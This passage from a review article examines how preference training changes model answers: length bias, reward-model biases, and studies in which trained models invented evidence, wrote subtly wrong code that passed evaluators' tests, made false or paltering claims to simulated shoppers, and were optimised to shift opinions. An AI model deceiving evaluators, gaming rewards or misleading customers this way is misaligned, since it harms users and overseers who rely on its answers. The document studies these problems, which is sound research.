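This value is highest when an answer has exactly the target length. Language models, used in place of human raters, then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The last column of the table shows a simpler alternative, which is to draw eight answers from the starting model and keep the longest.

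| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Gain not due to length | Win rate, normal PPO | Win rate, length-only PPO | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the figure was 15%. The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that comes with it. For example, a 230-token answer may make a useful point that doesn't fit in 100 tokens.

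The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of PPO's improvement in win rate, but this doesn't mean that judges simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while length-only PPO averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptively to reach the target length, but nobody checked whether the added description was accurate.

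DPO also makes answers longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. This experiment also isolates the preference stage, since it began with instruction-tuned models.

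A rough calculation shows how a gap of four tokens could have this effect. Suppose raters reward each extra token by the same small amount, and the starting model's answer lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a long tail. That shape fits the dialogue data fairly well. If m is the average length and g is the gap between preferred and rejected answers, the reward per token is about g / m². The formula for ideal training then gives

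average length after training = m / (1 − β × g / m)

With m = 78 and g = 3.9, the average rises to 87 tokens at β = 2 and 156 at β = 10. At β = 20 the denominator reaches zero, so the penalty can no longer limit length. Park and colleagues used the equivalents of these three strengths and found that weaker penalties led to longer answers. Yet the assumed bias is so small that, given two answers that differed by 75 tokens, a rater would choose the longer one about 51% of the time.

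Park and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the reward that a DPO model implicitly assigns to each answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote. A bias too weak to notice in the data may therefore have grown once the model began writing answers longer than any that raters had compared. Both explanations could be partly right.

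### What length control has changed

Those experiments used small models that are now several years old, and researchers have since developed several ways to control length. Park and colleagues added a term to the DPO formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((1/β) × (log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − log[π(B) / π₀(B)]) + α × (length of A − length of B))

The new term attributes part of each choice to length, so the model can fit the raters' choices without raising the probability of long answers as much. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of its first pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The length-controlled version kept improving over two passes and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favor long ones, so the shorter answers did better despite this bias. *Length Desensitization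 in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter.

Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the models' answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used test in which a judge model compares answers, now has a length-controlled score that estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. A high win rate measured before such controls existed may mostly reflect longer answers.

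Developers also choose preference data to make reward models less sensitive to length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including several of the best available, on school mathematics. For each problem they had a model produce a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

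All five reward models failed this test, but their biases differed. An older one from OpenAssistant picked the correct solution no more often than chance when both were of ordinary length, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the bias toward long answers caused the bias against them.

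The newer reward models don't necessarily penalize length everywhere. On the varied prompts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, a leading reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.27. That may be partly justified, since some requests need long answers. A reward model can penalize padding in arithmetic and still reward length in an essay or in advice, where a judge can't easily tell what is padding.

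Fein and colleagues also corrected the bias inside the reward models. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that separates padded solutions from concise ones, then removed it:

x′ = x − (p · x)p

Here x is the internal activity and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. This is roughly the reverse of Xu's steering towards analogy. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias had therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, perhaps because the candidates contained little deliberate padding.

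*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which two common methods of reducing length bias lowered reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their error rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. The paper also argues that sycophancy and expressed confidence are the cues most likely to grow stronger when developers correct for length alone. If so, training could produce shorter but more assertive answers.

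Preference optimization can shorten answers, but this depends on whether the reward model has something better than length to learn from. Singhal and colleagues balanced preference datasets so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 for the starting model, and the judges preferred them to normal PPO's answers 57% of the time.

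### Structure, jargon and vagueness

Reward models also favor features other than length. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add one feature at a time and found that reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. People also tended to prefer lists, so the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of those comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

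A trained model that uses many lists may be giving people what they want, since raters in the reward models' training data chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. Jargon and vagueness are more likely than lists to be features that training rewards more than readers do. As an example of vagueness, one answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague version says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

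Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may do well because they are hard to prove wrong, but did not test this. For example, a rater can check the claim that exercise reduces visceral fat more easily than the claim that it supports health. Most of the study's questions on vagueness came from researchers asking about language technology, who would normally need specifics.

They then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had been given more of an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. It rose by about 5 points for structure and 4 for flattery because the correction overshot, as can happen with length, and the models now favored those features less than people did.

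Reward models also respond to less obvious features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats exclamation marks, bold type and the number of paragraphs as possible sources of bias. Fein and colleagues found that rewards also correlate with how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2–0.4 for some models. If a model's style raises the reward, training could reinforce that style even when no rater likes it.

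Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues trained a chat model with these reward models, so their results show which features a reward would favor but not how much a chat model's style would change.

### Register in base and chat models

Register is the style that suits a particular kind of writing, such as a news report or a personal letter. Several studies compare the register of base models and released chat models, so none of them isolates the effect of preference optimization.

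Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of contemporary British texts and compared their continuations with the originals. They scored each text on six dimensions the linguist Douglas Biber derived from grammatical features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from involved, conversational writing to dense informational writing. Another measures overt persuasion, using features such as "should" and "must".

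The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts most closely overall. Most models wrote texts that were more informational and more explicit about what they referred to, although davinci-002, an early OpenAI base model, showed little of the shift towards explicitness. Milička and colleagues don't list overt persuasion among the dimensions that shifted in a consistent direction. They note that a 2025 study by Reinhart and colleagues also found base models closer to human style.

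A dense, explicit style could still persuade, since readers may associate it with encyclopedias and expert reports. But the persuasion scores are based on grammatical features, so a high score doesn't mean a text is convincing. The chat version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and these failed continuations clustered at a positive persuasion score.

Prompts account for some of the difference. The base models continued the text without instructions, while the chat models had to be told to continue it in the same style. Given the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 models than like itself with a short instruction. The same weights can therefore produce noticeably different styles, as the elicitation view would predict.

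In a newer study, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) reaches a different conclusion about tuning. Thirteen models wrote essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change. A program counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points and phrases such as "delve into", and compared their frequency with that in large collections of human writing. Four of the models were base models with a matching instruct version.

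Averaged across the features, the instruct version's ratio to human writing was 1,194% higher than the base version's for OLMo 2 1B, 174% higher for Llama 3.2 3B, 138% higher for Mistral 7B and 14% lower for Llama 3.1 8B. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.26 to 0.89), and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not cause the familiar AI style.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A test on 24 features can easily miss a real increase when a few of them vary by factors of hundreds. The OLMo result depends heavily on headers, which account for more than 80% of the instruct model's average. OLMo's human baseline contained almost no headers, so the model appeared to use them about 2,100 times as often as humans did. The same rate would be about 2.6 times the human baseline used for most of the other models. The two Mistral models also came from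 different releases.

Some stylistic habits become rarer after tuning. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B each write essays on ten everyday topics. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the instruct model used none. The base model also produced 28 formatting features, such as headers, bullet points and bold type, while the instruct model produced 5. The samples were small, and the base model used only four dashes in total, but Mahapatra also found a slight fall for this pair.

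The direction of such changes seems to depend on the developer. Without style instructions, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while the later GPT-5.4 used 1.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Freeburg attributes the differences mainly to post-training, although the companies' pretraining data also differ and outsiders cannot test their base models. The results suggest that post-training does not always add more of the same rhetorical habits.

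Longer replies can also make other features seem more common. Speakers often echo each other's grammar, and a model that did so might seem more agreeable or attentive. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, compared eight pairs of base and instruct models replying in everyday dialogues. The odds that a reply reused a given grammatical pattern from the previous turn were 56% higher for the instruct models, but their replies also contained more patterns overall. Among replies with similar numbers of patterns, the odds were about 40% lower for the instruct models.

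There are few comparable measurements of current models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence up to October 2026 and found that most published studies covered earlier generations. Some users of the newest models still complained about stock phrases, and some reported clearer prose.

### Longer reasoning and longer defense

The word count of an answer doesn't show how much of it is reasoning that helped the model reach its conclusion and how much is a defense of a conclusion it had already reached. In a mathematics problem, writing out intermediate steps can change the final answer. Paragraphs added afterward to support that answer can't make it more correct, though they may make a reader more likely to accept it.

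A model that writes its steps before its answer may still have given the same answer without them. A better test of reasoning is to shorten or remove the steps and see whether accuracy falls. To test how well an explanation defends an answer, researchers can keep the answer fixed, vary the length of the explanation and measure how often readers accept the answer.

Fein and colleagues came close to this second test by padding correct solutions without changing their answers, but they measured reward models' scores rather than readers' beliefs. Among their unpadded solutions, the incorrect ones were slightly longer on average, so length can be a poor guide to correctness. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measured whether the longer answers were more accurate, so the extra length could have been useful explanation, padding or both.

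The length of a justification is harder to measure in recent models that reason at length before replying. Wu and colleagues warn that reported token totals may combine this reasoning with the final answer. A model could reason for thousands of tokens and then reply in one sentence, so a high total does not necessarily mean a long justification. Studies of persuasion therefore need to count the text that readers see separately from the reasoning.

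## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

Scores from a reward model can't show whether people believe a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues tested this by paying people to find mistakes in answers that models wrote before and after preference training. A later team found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained some of the models. The dispute matters for the verification view because the two teams' reward models differed in what they could check.

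### Judging answers about stories and programs

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult problems that the model had to solve in Python.

The starting model for reading was the Llama 2 7B base model fine-tuned on 531 example answers with arguments. The starting model for programming was DeepSeek-Coder 7B fine-tuned on 2,148 correct programs. The comparison therefore starts from instruction-tuned models rather than base models.

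They then trained these models with PPO, using one of three rewards. For reading, they used either a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions or a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

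The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

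After training, evaluators approved more answers in all three settings, but accuracy barely changed. The table shows the increase in approval in percentage points, the false approval rate, and the evaluation error, which is how often evaluators either approved a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

| Setting | Increase in approval | False approval, before → after | Evaluation error, before → after |
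|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false approval rates come from roughly 100 questions in each setting, so the exact increases are uncertain. But error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming.

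The other columns indicate where the extra approval went. Approval counts right and wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Evaluation error counts wrong answers they accepted and right answers they rejected. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, then

increase in accepted wrong answers = (increase in approval + increase in evaluation error) / 2

where each quantity is a share of all answers. The result is 10.8 points for the task-specific reward, 8.4 for the general reward and 14.4 for programming. Accepted right answers would have fallen by 4.8 points in the first setting, risen by 1.0 in the second and stayed level in the third. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers.

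This is a little surprising, since more persuasive arguments should also win more approval for correct answers. Evaluators who noticed an invented quotation may have rejected the answer even when it was correct, but nobody tested this.

Evaluators were still careful when they judged the trained models' answers. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

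### How the wrong answers won approval

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout and made up better evidence. On a question about open-access journals, both versions chose the same wrong answer, but the trained one supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

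The trained model also made subtler errors of cause and effect. Evaluators often caught the starting model's fallacies, which were more obvious.

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's could pass all three to five that an evaluator wrote. One passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The trained model's wrong programs also had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, which made them harder to check by reading. These programs were less likely to contain the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

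The programming reward was higher for code that worked on simple inputs, and evaluators mostly tried simple inputs. None of this involves firm wording or orderly argument, so counting strengtheners or headings would not have detected the change.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a detector that had worked almost perfectly on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The detector did little better than chance on their own trained model.

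### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the 2026 blog track of the ICLR machine learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original study's reading experiment with the general reward. As in the original study, reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models each favored one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The original study's starting model also favored one letter, choosing B for 88.5% of questions.

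They traced this to the training code, which cut each story off after about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o rated about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. As a check, they had GPT-4o answer the questions from the full stories, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the story. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it doesn't penalize the language model for inventing evidence.

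Readers of the original paper had little chance to notice that the task-specific reward model did not receive the passage. A table in the appendix omits the passage from that model's inputs, but also from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received a shortened version.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. To handle the longer text, they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the prompts. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while the original study's model had stayed at about 50%.

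Some of this gain may come from learning to finish answers in the required format. In the training curves, accuracy starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many early answers were incomplete or unreadable. The new reward prompt also supplied not only the story but an instruction to judge whether the answer was correct, and marks showing which quotations matched the text.

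To separate the effect of the missing text from the other changes, the team kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

In the same test, reward hacking (reward rising while accuracy falls) didn't return when they removed the information again. This complicates their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for reward hacking in the original setup. The change of model or prompts must have been enough to prevent it, but they didn't test which. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile.

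Their definition of reward hacking also excludes the case where reward rises while accuracy stays flat. That case matters most here because the model may still be learning to defend its guesses more convincingly. Wen and colleagues reported almost exactly this pattern, with approval rising and accuracy changing little.

The problems in the programming task were milder. The code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs that are harder to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, and they did not retrain the programming model.

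### The reply and the missing human study

Chandna and colleagues posted an earlier version of their critique in December 2025, together with a reply from the original team. In the reply, Wen and colleagues said the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor, and said they had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving people. They withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They added that shortening texts is common in widely used training software, but accepted that the largest AI companies can probably afford to train on full texts.

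They also pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges had no access to the story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a debate between two sides or a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

The reply is somewhat convincing. In the original study, evaluators had the whole passage, but it was long and they had only three minutes. They misjudged 41–43% of the starting model's answers, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. A reward model trained on such rushed judgments might have learned little about correctness even if it had seen every story.

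But the paper presented its setup as standard RLHF, even though it isn't standard for the language model to be unable to read the question's source. Developers can also give a reward model more information than hurried raters can use, as the corrected experiment did. The reading results are therefore good evidence of what happens when the reward can't detect errors, but we can't infer much from them about how often ordinary preference training makes wrong answers more convincing.

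The critique also does not test the main finding from the human evaluations. It covers one of the three settings, and nobody showed the corrected model's answers to human evaluators. The corrected model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and its arguments for those answers might have been more convincing than before. The new prompt would have made this harder to measure, because it told the model to write in a "scholarly yet assertive tone".

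Suppose the corrected model's wrong answers had become as convincing as those in the original study, with false approval rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, evaluators would accept a wrong answer on 51% × 46.7% = 24% of all questions. After training, they would accept one on 28% × 70.2% = 20%. Users would end up with slightly fewer mistaken beliefs, even though each mistake would be much harder to spot. False approval would have to reach 85% to cancel out the gain in accuracy.

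### The case for the verification view

According to the verification view, preference training rewards rhetoric to the extent that the evaluator can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the evaluator can tell, a model gets more reward by being right, so training should mostly improve its accuracy.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) theoretically analyzes preference training when evaluators see only part of what a model has done. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the user takes the absence of an error message as a sign of success, hiding an error earns a better rating than showing it.

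Let G be the true value of an outcome and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. The difference between them is

G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the outcome and E⁻ the amount by which they underestimate it. At most one of the two is above zero for any outcome.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF leads to the behavior with the highest average G_obs. If this behavior is worse than the best one available, it still looks at least as good, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger on average. This requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

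Lang and colleagues call an increase in E⁺ "deceptive inflation", since the evaluator overrates the outcome. They call a decrease in E⁻ "overjustification" when the model gives up some real value to make a better impression. Their example is an assistant that clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs. A long defense of a correct answer could similarly reassure readers while taking more of their time.

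If the evaluator sees everything, G_obs equals G and neither problem can arise. But the proof assumes that evaluators judge sensibly whatever they see. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic, and the reading task shows why, since its hurried evaluators could see the whole passage but couldn't use most of it.

The theory also doesn't imply that poor visibility always leads to deception. If developers know what evaluators can see and what evaluators believe about the rest, they can sometimes infer what the evaluators value. In other cases, the feedback is compatible with several different goals, and collecting more of it doesn't show which one is right.

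Wen and colleagues tested the verification view by repeating the training with a reward for true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and false approval rose much less than it had under the original rewards.

The models rewarded for true correctness were not always better at convincing people when they were right. Their accuracy improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the explanation, so the explanations were often unconvincing and many evaluators marked themselves unsure. In programming, where the program is the whole answer, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched correctness better.

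This result and the corrected reading experiment fit the verification view well, since in both a reward based on better information led to higher accuracy. Shapira and colleagues' finding that some reward models favor agreement on a minority of prompts also fits, because a reward can be based on good information for some questions and not others.

The verification view is less applicable where nobody can check the answer, as with most political opinions or predictions about the distant future. A reward can also favor both correctness and style. In the worked example from the section on optimization, such a reward reduced the number of wrong answers but made the remaining ones more assertive. The verification view predicts fewer mistakes under a good reward, but the remaining mistakes won't necessarily be easier to catch. It can therefore be right about accuracy while the selection view is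 right about the errors that remain.

### A shopping assistant rewarded for satisfaction

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment, varying the information available to a model and then checking its answers to a customer. They trained shopping assistants on simulated conversations in which the assistant had a table of features for three products that the customer could not see. The customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it.

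Llama 3.1 70B, rather than a person, supplied the training feedback. It played a customer who had talked to chatbots in two online stores, and it chose the store with the more satisfactory service. It made this choice before it was shown whether the product met the requirement, so an assistant could earn the reward by giving good news even if the news was false.

To check this stand-in, the team showed ten of the scenarios to 30 people each, and the majority agreed with the model's choice every time. With only ten scenarios, though, a judge that disagreed with people on a fifth of all scenarios would still match them on all ten about 11% of the time.

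Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then examined what the trained assistants said. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about that feature. The table shows how often the assistant said the product had the feature.

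| What the assistant was told | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

Both papers call the starting models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, without saying whether these were the pretrained or the chat versions. They were probably the chat versions, because in the published examples, even before this training, the models open with phrases like "I'd be happy to help you with that" and compare the products in an orderly way. If they were chat versions, the experiment gave them a second round of preference training, and its "before" figures were not measured on a base model.

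The numbers are close to what ideal training on a reward that ignores truth would produce. In the formula for ideal training, a fixed bonus for saying yes multiplies the odds of a yes by the same factor whatever the facts are. For Llama 3 8B, the odds of a yes rose about 21-fold when there was no information, 16-fold when the feature was absent and 6-fold when it was present. A reward that favored true answers should have raised the odds most when the feature was present, but they rose least in that case. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages over many prompts.

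The assistants don't seem to have lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between this belief and what the assistant told the customer. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely (or consistently contradict them), and 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The assistant's claims came apart from its beliefs, much as the wording of chat models can come apart from their internal probabilities.

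In the reading study, Wen and colleagues held the wrong answer fixed and found that people accepted it more often. Liang and colleagues found that the assistant made more false claims, which is little evidence of whether each false claim had become more convincing.

### How far the habit spread

The assistants also learned to mislead without saying anything false. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two products that had one. After training, it recommended a cheaper product whose filter type wasn't listed, said it "may meet" the requirement, and praised it for being bagless and popular.

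Liang and colleagues had a language model check the shopping conversations for paltering (misleading with true statements), unverified claims, empty rhetoric and "weasel words" such as "might" and "many experts say". After preference training, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%.

The rise in weasel words conflicts with the idea that preference training simply removes hedges. "Might" counts as a weakener, but a salesperson who says a television might have the feature you want is encouraging you to buy it. Vague optimism could earn the reward here just as firm wording could, and counting weakeners would have made the assistant look more cautious.

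The changes were far smaller outside shopping. The four habits rose by about 8–10% on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, such as financial adviser and car salesperson, and by about 4–10% on a set of political questions. Some spread is notable because the assistants had trained only on shopping, but this narrow reward did not make them generally deceptive.

Small changes on these measures are also hard to trust. When ten people labeled each conversation for the same habits, their agreement was barely above chance. The judge model matched the majority label in 70–90% of cases. The false claims about product features are stronger evidence because the researchers knew the right answer, although they still relied on a language model to identify what the assistant had claimed.

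### Feedback after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also tested a remedy that is directly relevant to the verification view, which they call hindsight feedback. They trained a second set of assistants in the same way, except that the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the service.

Each purchase's score measured its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. With PPO and immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but purchases scored higher, at 0.18.

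The team then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, assigning half to each version. Both versions had been trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using hindsight feedback.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
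| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. Both versions used the same starting model and training method, so the difference comes from what the simulated customer knew when giving feedback. This is the clearest support for the verification view among these studies. But the human test did not include the model from before training, so it can't show how much immediate feedback worsened people's decisions.

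Training with hindsight still left some incentive to mislead, because the simulated customer learned about the product it had bought but not about the ones it had passed over. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only a $950 dishwasher qualified, and left out a $770 one that also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, which did have adjustable racks.

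## Whether post-training changes how far models move people's opinions

The simulated customers could find out whether the assistant had misled them by checking whether the dishwasher had adjustable racks. Someone who changes their mind about immigration after talking to a chatbot seldom has such a clear way to tell whether it misled them.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain, which are among the largest studies of how models change people's opinions. The experiments had 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357. Most participants talked with one of 19 models for two to ten turns. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the effects below are in points on that scale.

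A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### The same tuning for models of every size

To test whether larger models persuade better, the team needed models that differed in size but not in post-training. They fine-tuned open Llama and Qwen models on the same 100,000 conversations from Ultrachat, a public dataset of general dialogue. This taught the models to hold a conversation. It was not aimed at persuasion and included no preference optimization.

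With the tuning held constant, persuasive effect rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, moved people by 1.2 points and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, by 8.7. The line that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to these models is, for the first experiment,

effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(pretraining compute / 10²¹)

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations. Ten times as much compute adds 1.83 points, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 2.25. This supports the elicitation view's claim that much of the ability to persuade comes from pretraining. But larger models may also be better at following an instruction to persuade, which would raise the slope even if their rhetoric were no better.

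When the team included models that companies had tuned themselves, the slope was 1.59 points. Among those models alone, it was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in post-training may have hidden any effect of size.

### Developers' tuning compared with uniform tuning

The study comes closest to showing what full post-training adds with two models built on Qwen 1.5 72B, one with the team's uniform tuning and the other the developer's own chat version. The table lists both with three other models from the first experiment. The last column gives the fitted line's value at each model's compute, which for GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

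| Model | Who tuned it | Measured effect | Effect expected with uniform tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 72B | Research team | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B Chat | Developer | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B Chat | Developer | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Research team | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Developer | 8.4 | 8.8 |

The developer's version of Qwen 72B moved people 2.4 points further than the uniformly tuned one. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.0 points, so the difference is probably real. At the slope above, a uniformly tuned model would need about 20 times as much pretraining compute to gain those 2.4 points.

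This gain cannot be credited to preference optimization, because the two versions differ in all of their post-training, including the number and quality of the example answers. The developer's version may have been better at following the instruction to persuade. GPT-4o also had a developer's full post-training, yet it was no more persuasive than Llama 3.1 405B, which had only the uniform tuning and used a similar amount of compute. The Qwen comparison also did not include a base model.

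Two releases of GPT-4o also show that post-training can matter a great deal. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version moved people's opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in size and different only in post-training. The gain is larger than the 3.2 points their pooled line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. But outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained the two versions, so the cause could be a new reward, new example answers or something else.

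### Selecting replies that change minds

In the second experiment, the team tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and 405B more persuasive in two ways. One was further supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other was a form of best-of-N sampling. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move.

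Selecting replies added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. Imitating persuasive conversations added 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This increase of about 50% is close to the largest gain they report from post-training, 51%.

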